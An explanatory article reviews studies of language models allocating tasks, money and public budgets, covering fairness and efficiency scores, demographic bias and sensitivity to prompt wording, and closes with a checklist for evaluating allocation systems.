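*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models distribute work across a population. The researchers asked 20 models to assign maths problems and factual questions to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. Each model assigned one task at a time, saw whether the recipient succeeded and what the attempt cost, and then chose the next recipient. The researchers treated each task as a job opportunity, so a recipient with more tasks had more welfare. They built 63 sequences of 50 tasks in which the same recipients tended to do best,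 so that sharing the work equally would conflict with maximising output.

Fairness in the benchmark is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and equals 1 when everyone gets the same number of tasks. Efficiency is the number of successes divided by total cost. The overall score is fairness times efficiency. The table compares the best and worst models with simple rules.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
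|---|---|---|---|
| Choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | **0.96** | 38.9 | **36.5** |
| Choose from those with the best results so far | 0.25 | **122.2** | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Choose at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour efficiency at the expense of equality, but the models weren't very efficient either. All 20 shared out the tasks less equally than random choice did, and the highest efficiency score was 69.5, far below the 122.2 of a simple rule. Fifteen had a lower overall score than random choice, partly because some models relied too much on the ratings that recipients started with and too little on their actual results.

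Small changes to the instructions changed who got the work. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3's explanations to one sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Across ten models, promising rewards for equality or threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. Appeals to evidence or moral values had less effect. An official who asks for shorter answers to save money could therefore change who gets the work without meaning to.

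These models date from 2025, but tests published in 2026 also found that results depend on the set-up. Lukk had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, education or medical bills, and used names to signal race and gender. When only the names differed, most models split the money equally, and the average gap by race was $36. When the requests also told different stories, the gap rose to $121. An audit that changes only the names can therefore understate bias. Changing the task could also reverse the direction of the bias, as models slightly favoured Asian claimants over White ones when rating people one at a time, but ranked Asian claimants slightly lower when comparing people side by side.

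Other studies compare models' choices with existing priorities. In Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, four models divided the social budgets of Spain and Germany. On average they gave pensions about 15%, while the actual share is 40–45%. Each model answered only six times per country. Actual budgets aren't necessarily fair, but a government that followed the models would have to break many promises to pensioners. Afane, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, asked models to allocate resources for testing children for lead across 136 American neighbourhoods. The models' average accuracy was 0.46 against the researchers' own priority score, and they often overlooked places with the most lead poisoning and untested children. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), models' rankings of homeless people had little or negative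 correlation with official scoring systems.

Simulated recipients can't show whether an allocation makes people better off. The small language models that stand in for people don't go hungry, complain, leave the programme or learn to exaggerate their needs when they get no tasks. The benchmark also treats every task as equally valuable to every recipient, so it can't test whether help goes to those who need it most.

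Evidence that an allocator benefits people has to come from the people it will serve, not from models asked to play their part. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgements with those of 150 people who were asked whether they would accept their share of an imaginary treasure. The models matched people's answers 55–67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest of the main models tested, reached 61%, below a much smaller model. People sometimes accepted a swap that left them worse off but helped someone else, while the models almost never did. Simulation can still reveal that an allocator is erratic or biased before it affects anyone.

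### What an evaluation report should contain

- Whom the system affects, including people who don't use it, and whom the test left out.
- What share of people received the new version, and whether outcomes also changed for everyone else.
- Whether the operator randomised people, places or periods, how many there were, and the smallest effect the test could reliably detect.
- Results for each group at risk, with the largest harm that the data can't rule out.
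- Effects on the proxy, on people's own assessments and on the final result, with an account of those who dropped out.
- For estimates from old records, the decisions that the old system rarely or never made.
- For a language model, the exact version and instructions, and how far the results changed when the wording did.
- What result would lead the operator to change or stop the system, and who would make that decision.
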